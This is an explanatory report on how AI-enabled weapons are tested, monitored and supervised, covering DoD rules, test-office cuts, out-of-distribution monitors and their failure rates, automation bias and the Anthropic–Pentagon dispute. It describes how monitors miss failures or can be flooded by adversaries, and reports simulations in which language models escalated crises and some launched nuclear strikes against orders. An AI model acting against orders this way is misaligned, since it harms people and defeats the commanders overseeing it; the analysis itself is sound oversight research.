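When programmers change one rule in conventional software, they can often work out which functions depend on it and concentrate their tests there. Retraining can change millions of a model's parameters at once. The 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed show how much a model's behavior can change without affecting its score on the ordinary test. An army that retrains its detector on winter footage may improve it in snow but make it worse in dust, even if the old version had passed its tests in dust.

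Some of the evidence from testing an old model may still apply to the new one. Suppose the old model's failure rate is at most f, and the new model gives a different answer on a share d of inputs. Even if every changed answer is wrong, the new failure rate is at most f + d. If the old model went through 3,000 trials without a failure, f is 0.1%. If the new model differs on 1% of inputs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

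Engineers can recover much of the loss by running both versions of the model on the recordings of the 3,000 trials and having people check the 30 or so answers that changed. This works well for a detector that only labels pictures, but less well for a drone that steers by its own output. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, it sees pictures that the recordings don't contain. Engineers also can't use the recordings to check how the new version behaves in conditions missing from the old trials.

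Test results can also stop applying even if nobody changes the model. The National Academies chapter points out that an update to a sensor's software, dirt on the sensor or a changing landscape can shift the data the model receives. Browne and Bailey conclude that a system can be ready when soldiers receive it and later become "un-ready".

The need for testing limits how fast an army can safely update its weapons. If each new version needs 300 live trials and the army can run 20 a day, testing takes 15 days, so weekly updates are impossible. The army must run fewer live trials per version, rely more on recordings and simulation, or update less often.

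### What US rules demand

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, sets testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when the system runs as a whole, the kind of failure Perrow described.

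Much of this effort is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which the directive defines to include unacceptable harm to bystanders even when the weapon hits the right target. But the directive sets no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to be set under the oversight of the department's research chief. A programme could claim "sufficient confidence" after 60 or 3,000 trials without a failure.

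Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before soldiers receive them. At the second review, they must verify that tests assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, inputs and use. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they fire only at objects such as missiles and an operator can stop them. Patriot was in a similar defensive role when it shot down the two friendly jets in 2003. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons.

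Neither the exemption nor the waiver removes the duty to test. The testing rules apply no matter how the military buys a weapon or whether the Pentagon's central test office oversees it. After the first operational tests, engineers must test any later changes to make sure those changes have not damaged critical safety features.

Some of these rules fit conventional software better than trained models. A new or revised "operating state" triggers extra tests, and changes in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole weapon. A retrained detector can keep the same states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, but recognise different things as tanks. The general duty to test changes covers retraining, but the directive does not specify how much testing is required.

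The directive assigns detailed guidance on testing AI to the department's chief digital and AI officer. It adopts the principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing should take place within those uses throughout a system's life. This is a sensible way to establish the conditions in which a system works, but it gives testers little reason to explore what happens outside them. The White House memorandum of June 2026 sets a broader goal by including performance outside intended conditions in its definition of robustness. It ordered officials to submit, by early October, standard methods for testing national security AI and called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

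### From the 2023 study to the 2026 rewrite

The National Academies study came out in the same year as the directive, and much of its diagnosis is still accurate. It warned that a model trained without data from below-freezing weather would be inaccurate in the cold, that gradual distribution shifts are hard to detect, and that AI models "do not know what they do not know". It urged the Air Force to have its red teams work closely with its testers, so that the regular tests cover each weakness the red teams find.

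Two years later, Browne and Bailey still argued that the military's readiness ratings miss these problems. They proposed that every AI system pass five checks, including checks of its data quality and its operators' readiness. They also quoted a national commission's finding that agencies "lack common metrics" for judging whether AI will perform as intended. The standard methods that the White House ordered in 2026 are meant to fill part of this gap.

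The same memorandum ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the department has since issued it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the rules.

A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the technology. A new version could, for instance, specify how much testing a retrained model needs. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that a rushed rewrite would instead shorten testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect US and allied forces if the revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms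 Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but that approval does not make them law.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Testing rules depend on people who can check that tests were done properly. Each armed service tests its own weapons, and since 1983 the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has provided an independent check. Congress created the office after scandals involving, among other things, rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons on its oversight list meet them, and approves those weapons' test plans.

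In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, as Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted the authorised civilian posts. Its figures, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), show a partial recovery:

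| Area of work | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give a different number of posts before the cuts. In an August letter on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, members of the House and Senate armed services committees cite 126 authorised civilian posts, a figure also taken from GAO's audit. All the sources give 30 posts after the cuts.

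The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on the table, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to almost six in June 2025, then fell to just under four. GAO says several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain all 92 removals.

Averages also do not show the loss of expertise. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The order also ended support from an outside research institute that managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to those data for about two months. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's conclusion that the changes raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

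Programmes on the Pentagon's fast track are particularly concerning because they skip many of the usual steps. The Pentagon's testing office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes. GAO heard concerns that the services might be using the fast track to avoid operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons on any track, but the services largely oversee their own testing for the other 95 or so programmes.

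Outsiders can check less than before because, according to the August letter, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. The latest of these, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), says that the office "continued its mission" of ensuring adequate testing and independent evaluation.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon says the office had grown beyond the job Congress gave it. Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites a review that found redundant and non-essential work which slowed the delivery of weapons. The order is estimated to save more than $300 million a year, though the August letter includes a complaint that Congress has not seen the analysis behind the cuts. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told CNN that the change would return the office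 to its "statutory intent as an oversight body". Some former officials partly agreed, telling Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the services still run the tests.

A broader argument for speed is that soldiers may die while a useful weapon waits for approval, and the enemy may change tactics during six months of careful tests, leaving the results out of date. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants to link drone purchasing to combat use, so that soldiers and engineers can improve the drones in quick cycles. This could fix the poor communication between users and developers that Ding blames for earlier accidents.

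The argument for finding faults in combat instead of in trials is strongest for cheap drones with common faults. If one attack in 20 fails, soldiers will find out within days and can tell the engineers. The argument is much weaker for rare and disastrous faults, such as an attack on friendly troops once in 10,000 uses. An army that skips trials for these faults will learn about them in combat, perhaps after it has installed the same software on thousands of drones.

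A weapon can be developed quickly without being tested less. In December 2025, GAO recommended rapid, repeated tests with testers involved from the start, and found that Pentagon policy for most weapons spending largely did not require this. Testers who join a project early can design trials while engineers are still building the weapon, and can rerun them after each update. But this takes more of the testers' time. According to the August letter, the Pentagon had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations. Congress has passed a law requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job.

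### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would change

The new command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, it is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. Each service will also set up its own component, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

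So far the Autonomous Warfare Command exists mainly as a plan. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets targets of 7 January for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning operations, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon also plans to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

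A single command could improve testing by pooling recordings from every service, so that a failure in one unit's drones could be used to test everyone else's. But it could also put the same people in charge of buying drones quickly and deciding whether they are ready, which would make an outside check more valuable. The test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others it adds to its oversight list. Many cheap drones would probably not count as major programmes, so the office would have to add them to the list and find the staff to examine them.

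## Can a system detect unfamiliar conditions, and can people limit the harm?

Some of the conditions that testers missed will turn up during a mission. Engineers can add a monitor, a program that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Commanders can also limit where, when and how often a weapon fires, and put a person in a position to stop it.

### Ways to flag an unfamiliar input

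The simplest monitor discards the model's output or sends it to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%. This takes very little extra computation, but models can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs, and a threshold that suits one condition may not suit another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes an early test on street scenes. The threshold was set on clear days so that an object detector would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night the detector missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

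Taylor and colleagues propose making this trade-off explicit. Suppose a commander would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, and the detector gives an object a probability p of being real. Ignoring the object has an expected cost of λp, and reporting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The detector should therefore report the object if

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ at 9, it would report anything with at least a 10% chance of being real. The rule works only if p is accurate, and distribution shift can make it inaccurate.

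Another approach is to run several models and raise an alarm when they disagree. Five detectors that differ only in their random seed may all recognise a truck in summer but split three to two over a truck in smoke. This method takes advantage of underspecification, but it fails if all five models have learned the same shortcut. It also needs about five times as much computing power as a single model, which a small drone may not have.

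A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. If the training images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 140 is four standard deviations away, and the monitor flags it. Networks describe each image with hundreds of such numbers, called features. A common measure for many features at once is the Mahalanobis distance d:

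d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features, μ is the average list for the training images, and Σ records how the features vary together.

### Conformal prediction and the assumption behind it

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Engineers start with examples that have known answers and that the model did not train on. For each example, they calculate a score s(x, y), often 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off q. For a new input x, the system returns every answer y whose score is no higher than q:

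C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

If q is 0.7, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A drone could continue if the set contains only "truck", and ask for help if it contains "truck" and "bus". The guarantee is

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. It holds even for a poor model, which simply produces larger sets.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if the new example were shuffled in among the old ones, nobody could tell which was new. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, tested the method on photographs with artificial damage such as noise and fog. The sets should have included the right answer 90% of the time, but did so 79% of the time with the mildest damage, 59% at a middle level and 30% at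 the worst. Their average size rose only from 2.7 categories to 3.3, so an operator would have had little warning.

Recalibrating on damaged photographs with known answers restored 90% coverage, but at the worst level of damage the sets then averaged 339 of the 1,000 possible categories. A set that large can't identify a target, though it does show that the model is uncertain. An army may not have labelled examples in the first days of a war, but Correia and Louizos developed a correction that needs only unlabelled images from the new conditions, 300 in their main tests. The better version raised coverage at the worst level from 30% to 84%, with sets that averaged 266 categories.

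### How well detection works

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared seven detectors of unfamiliar images. They used 17 image collections, treating each in turn as the familiar one, and set every detector to wrongly flag 5% of the familiar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each of three detectors failed to flag. The third detector compares each image with thousands of words for things outside the familiar categories.

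| Familiar images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Outside words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 types of object and animal | 68% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 77% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| Small pictures of 100 types of thing | 87% | 39% | 89% |
| Average of 16 collections | 63.7% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of 16 collections | 98% | 96% | 89% |

The 34.9% was the best average of the seven detectors, and every detector let through more than 80% of unfamiliar images for at least one collection. Some of these tests are unfairly hard, because the "unfamiliar" pictures could include familiar types of object. But telling satellite images from ordinary photographs should be easy, yet the confidence method let 98% of the photographs through. An army that chose a detector based on one collection could therefore get one that is nearly useless for the army's own images.

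De la Jara and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm if any one of three signals looks unusual. In five stricter tests, combining the signals this way cut the share of cases that one common detector missed from 42.6% to 30.5%, at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

Unfamiliar things are harder to flag when they resemble familiar ones. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) failed to flag 61% of unfamiliar images that resembled known categories, compared with 18% of plainly different ones. A monitor would therefore probably flag a blizzard more reliably than a new rocket launcher mounted on a familiar truck.

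Better engineering can't remove this problem entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. For example, if farmers and a militia drive identical white pick-ups, a picture of a truck can't show whose it is. Even without overlap, detection can be impossible to learn. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that infinitely many combinations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs fit any finite set of training examples.

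Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if all unfamiliar inputs lie more than a fixed distance from all familiar ones. Many everyday images may nearly meet this condition, which could explain why detectors often work. But an enemy who disguises a launcher as a milk lorry is trying to make an unfamiliar input resemble a familiar one, which would break the condition.

### Why most alarms can be false

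Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. This is far better than the best average in the benchmark. An army uses it where 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so the chance that any one alarm is correct is

90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

If each alarm takes two minutes to check, one person would need 19.5 hours to check all 585, and 495 of those checks would find nothing unusual. A crew would therefore have good reason to treat the next alarm as false, even though ignoring it may be disastrous. If the crew skips half the alarms at random, it will find about 45 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs instead of 90. For half the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% without making the detector miss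 more unfamiliar inputs.

The same monitor is much more useful when conditions change for a long time:

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Alarms per 1,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 2% |
| 1% | 59 | 15% |
| 10% | 135 | 67% |
| 50% | 475 | 95% |

A crew could easily overlook a rise from 51 alarms to 59, but not a rise to 475 when the first snow falls. Commanders should therefore watch the rate of alarms as well as each alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) advises that a lasting shift in conditions will probably require full retraining, and that engineers must also update the operating envelope and the safety evidence.

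A monitor may correctly flag an input as unfamiliar even when the model handles it well, and the model may also make mistakes on familiar inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested how well three monitors catch a model's actual errors. The model had to find the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of aircraft landings and made an error on 20.2% of them. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating envelope. Another compared four properties of the image, including brightness, with the training images. The third looked for unusual activity inside the model.

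Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also unnecessarily rejected 31% of all the images, which the model had handled correctly. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left the error rate at about 20.2%, so the monitors lowered it only slightly despite rejecting so many images. The monitor inside the model did almost as well alone, leaving an error rate of 18.1% while rejecting only 11% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use.

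However, the internal monitor did badly when the researchers added noise to the images. At the highest noise level, the model failed on 81.6% of images, and the internal monitor caught only about one in 17 of those failures. The monitor that checked image properties caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a monitor for a driving model. The monitor caught 76.5% of failures in light fog but 60% in heavy fog, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2%. The test compared each foggy scene with a clear version of the same scene, which a vehicle on the road would not have. Both results are reasons to include a monitor that doesn't rely on the model, such as a separate light sensor.

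### What should happen after an alarm

A factory robot can usually stop safely and wait for a technician, but an air defence battery that stops may let a missile through. Suppose the battery uses the example monitor, classifies one object a second and holds fire for ten seconds after every alarm. Its 585 alarms could then keep it from firing for up to 98 minutes in less than three hours. An enemy who discovered what triggers the alarms could also use smoke or jamming to set them off and keep the battery from firing.

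Breaking off a drone attack is usually safer for bystanders, but soldiers who were counting on the strike may suffer. Sometimes the drone can circle and look again from another angle first. Targeting software can withhold a recommendation at little risk if analysts have hours to check the target, but if the target is about to move, they may miss it.

Handing the decision to a person helps only if that person has enough time and a working link, and preferably information the model lacks. If an alarm displays only "unfamiliar input", the operator has to work out what is wrong without help, perhaps after hours with nothing to do. The alarm would be more useful if it also showed the original image, the reason it was triggered and the readings from other sensors.

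Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, proposes deciding in advance how to handle identifications at each level of confidence. High confidence could allow immediate action, medium confidence could lead to human review, and low confidence would require more information. This would also help allies work together, because NATO members now apply different confidence thresholds. But the US Air Force program that reported 90% confidence and was right about 25% of the time would have qualified for immediate action. Confidence bands are safe only in conditions where someone has checked the model's calibration. An independent monitor should be able to move a high-confidence case to human review.

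A system can also continue in a reduced mode. An air-defence battery might keep tracking everything but fire automatically only at objects whose speed and path show that they are not aircraft. A drone might stop searching for targets but still fly to one its operator had already chosen. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of "graceful degradation", supported by monitoring during use, as an advantage of software-defined systems.

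For air defence, a reduced mode is often the best of the three options, because the battery still provides some protection but avoids the decisions it is most likely to get wrong. But engineers have to design and test this mode before the war, and it adds complexity, as Patriot's standby rule did in 2003. Crews need to know which mode the system is in, what it can still do by itself and exactly what will return it to normal.

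### Limits set in advance

A monitor has to recognise that something is wrong, while a limit on ammunition works even if nobody notices the problem. A drone with one warhead can make only one mistaken strike. For a weapon with more shots,

greatest possible harm = number of shots × greatest harm per shot

This cap holds for failures that nobody predicted.

Limiting the area and time in which a system operates reduces its chance of meeting an unfamiliar object. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours covers 200 square-kilometre-hours. Restricting it to 5 square kilometres for 20 minutes cuts that to about 1.7. If unfamiliar objects turn up evenly across the area and over time, the drone will meet 120 times fewer of them. Commanders can reduce the risk of harm further by choosing a place with few civilians, such as open sea instead of a town.

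Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A timer and a shot counter work regardless of what the camera shows. A boundary on a map depends on navigation, which an enemy can disrupt. A rule that the drone may attack only tanks may depend on the same model whose mistakes it is meant to contain. If the model labels a bus as a tank, the rule won't protect the bus. The rule would be more reliable if a separate sensor also checked the target, for example by detecting whether it is transmitting radar signals.

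Limits on each weapon may not be enough if a whole fleet has the same fault. If an army launches one-warhead drones in groups of 20 and checks the results before releasing the next group, it could catch a shared fault after 20 strikes. This requires time and a way to see what the drones hit, so it suits a planned attack better than defence against a sudden one.

Limits also have drawbacks. A battery that may fire only 20 interceptors without approval could be left waiting for permission when 40 missiles arrive. Limits also do not prevent harm from the actions they allow. A one-shot limit would not have saved the Tornado, and a tight boundary around the wrong building, as in the reported account of the Minab strike, would not protect the people inside.

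### How well people supervise

A human supervisor can notice things that no engineer thought to include in a rule, but automation bias can weaken that protection. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, even though the gauges were correct. Students without an aid noticed 97% of events.

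Suppose a targeting system's detector misses 5% of vehicles, and its operators behave like those students, missing 3% when they work alone. If the operators' errors were independent of the detector's, both would miss only 0.15% of vehicles (0.05 × 0.03). But if the operators miss 41% of the vehicles that the detector misses, both would miss about 2% (0.05 × 0.41), which is much worse but still better than operators working alone.

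The original detector misses 60% of vehicles in snow. The same operators using it there would miss about 25%, eight times as many as an operator alone. The detector would therefore help in familiar conditions but do serious harm in unfamiliar ones, unless the operators learned to rely on it less.

Missile crews have more training than students in a simulator and much more at stake, so these percentages may not apply to them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to military work by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from AI or a person. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is also only indirect evidence about soldiers, but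 it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting its errors.

### Short decision times and lost communications

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that time pressure makes automation bias worse, and that human supervisors in combat often approve a system's decisions without scrutinizing them. It proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group says people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more than about seven seconds adds little benefit. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and deciding whether a radar track is a missile may take longer.

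A five-second pause would matter little in a planned drone strike, but an operator who had to consider 60 incoming drones separately would need five minutes. The proposal therefore exempts defences that can't wait, so it protects least against rushed decisions. Commanders could also get a waiver for other missions if they notified Congress. The group calls the pause a minimum condition and says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the system.

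More time may not help a crew without better information. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, while the Royal Air Force inquiry's reconstruction gives about a minute. But even a minute would not by itself have let the crew know that the jet's IFF had failed.

Nobody can supervise a drone that has lost communications. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a drone that needs constant contact is useless once an enemy jams its link. Because nobody can call the drone back after it loses contact, commanders must decide before launch whether it should then return, attack a target that a person has already chosen, or search for a new one. Returning is the most cautious choice if the drone can still navigate. Attacking a chosen target keeps some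 human judgement, although a bus may have arrived since the operator last saw the place. Searching for a new target leaves the choice to the model, so it needs the tightest limits on area and time.

### When supervision helps

Human supervision can also introduce errors. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed but its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. She links the failure to poor preparation for such conditions.

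Supervisors are most useful when they understand the system's weaknesses, know what is happening around the target and are free to reject its advice. They also need evidence that the model didn't use. If an analyst checks a target by looking at the same blurred image, with the model's label already on it, the analyst may well repeat the model's mistake. A recent photograph from another sensor would be a better check. Asking the analyst to judge the image before seeing the label would also help, though it takes longer.

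Armies can measure how well their staff judge an AI's output. Kreps suggests giving several units identical inputs during exercises and comparing how they respond to the AI's output. The organisers could include some wrong recommendations and count how many each unit accepts when it has five seconds to decide and when it has five minutes. They could repeat the test with degraded sensors and missing IFF replies, then use the results to decide how much time and information a crew needs before its approval counts as a safeguard.

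## Do these failures rule out AI in some weapons?

Tests, alarms and supervisors will still let some mistakes through. Whether that justifies keeping AI out of a weapon depends on the AI and the weapon. The term "AI weapon" covers both a language model that picks targets in a city and a small program that steers an interceptor into a drone, and an argument against the language model may not apply to the program.

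### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was supplying the Pentagon with Claude when the two disagreed over this question in early 2026. Its contracts barred the military from using the model for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to agree.

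In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he thought they would need guardrails that don't exist yet, because without oversight they can't be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

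Much of the evidence on language models supports him. In the *WARBENCH* tests, even the best model planned much worse when reports conflicted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that current safety methods can't guarantee that frontier models will behave reliably in military use. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Those models are now old, and a simulated crisis is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in a real one.

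However, Amodei gave no failure rate and no threshold that would change his mind, so it is hard to say what would count as reliable enough. His argument also concerns models too large for a small drone to carry, and Phalanx and Harpy don't use trained models at all. He makes a good case against putting Claude in charge of a weapon today, but tests of an autonomous interceptor would have to show that it, too, is unreliable.

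### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon argued mostly that the law, not a supplier's contract, should limit what the military does with a model it has bought. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

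The Pentagon also has a reliability argument. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it won't refuse a task halfway through an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a version of this worry. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. But commanders can plan around a restriction written into a contract more easily than a hidden one, because they know about it in advance. Replacing Claude also wouldn't by itself make autonomous weapons more reliable, since any replacement would need the same tests.

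The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute, and they disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California found that the supply chain risk designation made under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other. The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

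Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The case concerns retaliation, procedure and the secretary's powers, so its outcome won't establish whether a language model can safely control a weapon.

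### What delay costs

Supporters of faster adoption point out that waiting also causes deaths, and that a country that falls behind may lose a war. The United States is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command for these reasons. The argument is stronger for Ukraine, because Russia attacks it every day.

Interceptor drones are probably Ukraine's best example. According to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the Ukrainian government-linked outlet UNITED24 Media, they reach success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance and now make nearly 30% of aerial kills. They also save expensive air defence missiles. The 95% is a best case, and it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. But an interceptor that wrongly attacks a bird or another drone usually does little harm, although debris can fall on people and a crewed aircraft nearby would be in danger.

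Attacks on people on the ground are harder to justify this way. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. These may have been the first soldiers killed by fully autonomous weapons, but his account is the only public evidence. If it is accurate, safety depended on choosing a place with no civilians or friendly troops, because the drones would have attacked them too.

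Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. So even a country fighting for survival has not officially concluded that it must give up human approval. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that this check is an illusion because operators nearly always feel pressure to defer to the machine. He also thinks a country facing an existential threat will use whatever it has. If he is right about the pressure, human approval protects people less than the rule suggests, but removing it would not make the weapon safer.

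A rough calculation shows when delay is worthwhile. Suppose a weapon saves b lives for every month of use and its mistakes kill h people a month. Testing would take t months and cut those deaths to g a month. Over a war that lasts T months from now, waiting saves more lives if

(h − g) × T > (b − g) × t

Suppose a weapon saves 20 lives a month but its mistakes kill 4 people a month, and three months of tests would cut those deaths to 1 a month. Waiting for the tests saves more lives than it loses only if the war lasts more than 19 months. If the untested weapon's mistakes kill 15 people a month instead, the war needs to last only a little over about four months.

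But nobody knows h before the tests. An army that assumes h is small may be right about an interceptor over open fields and badly wrong about a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town. The formula also treats a soldier's life and a bystander's as interchangeable, which the laws of war do not. And an army rarely has to choose between full use and none, because it can field a weapon in the conditions its tests have covered while it tests the rest.

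### Human error as the standard

People also attack the wrong targets. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. It is still not fully clear why, or whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked. If it didn't, the pilot may have had the same misleading information an automated system would have received.

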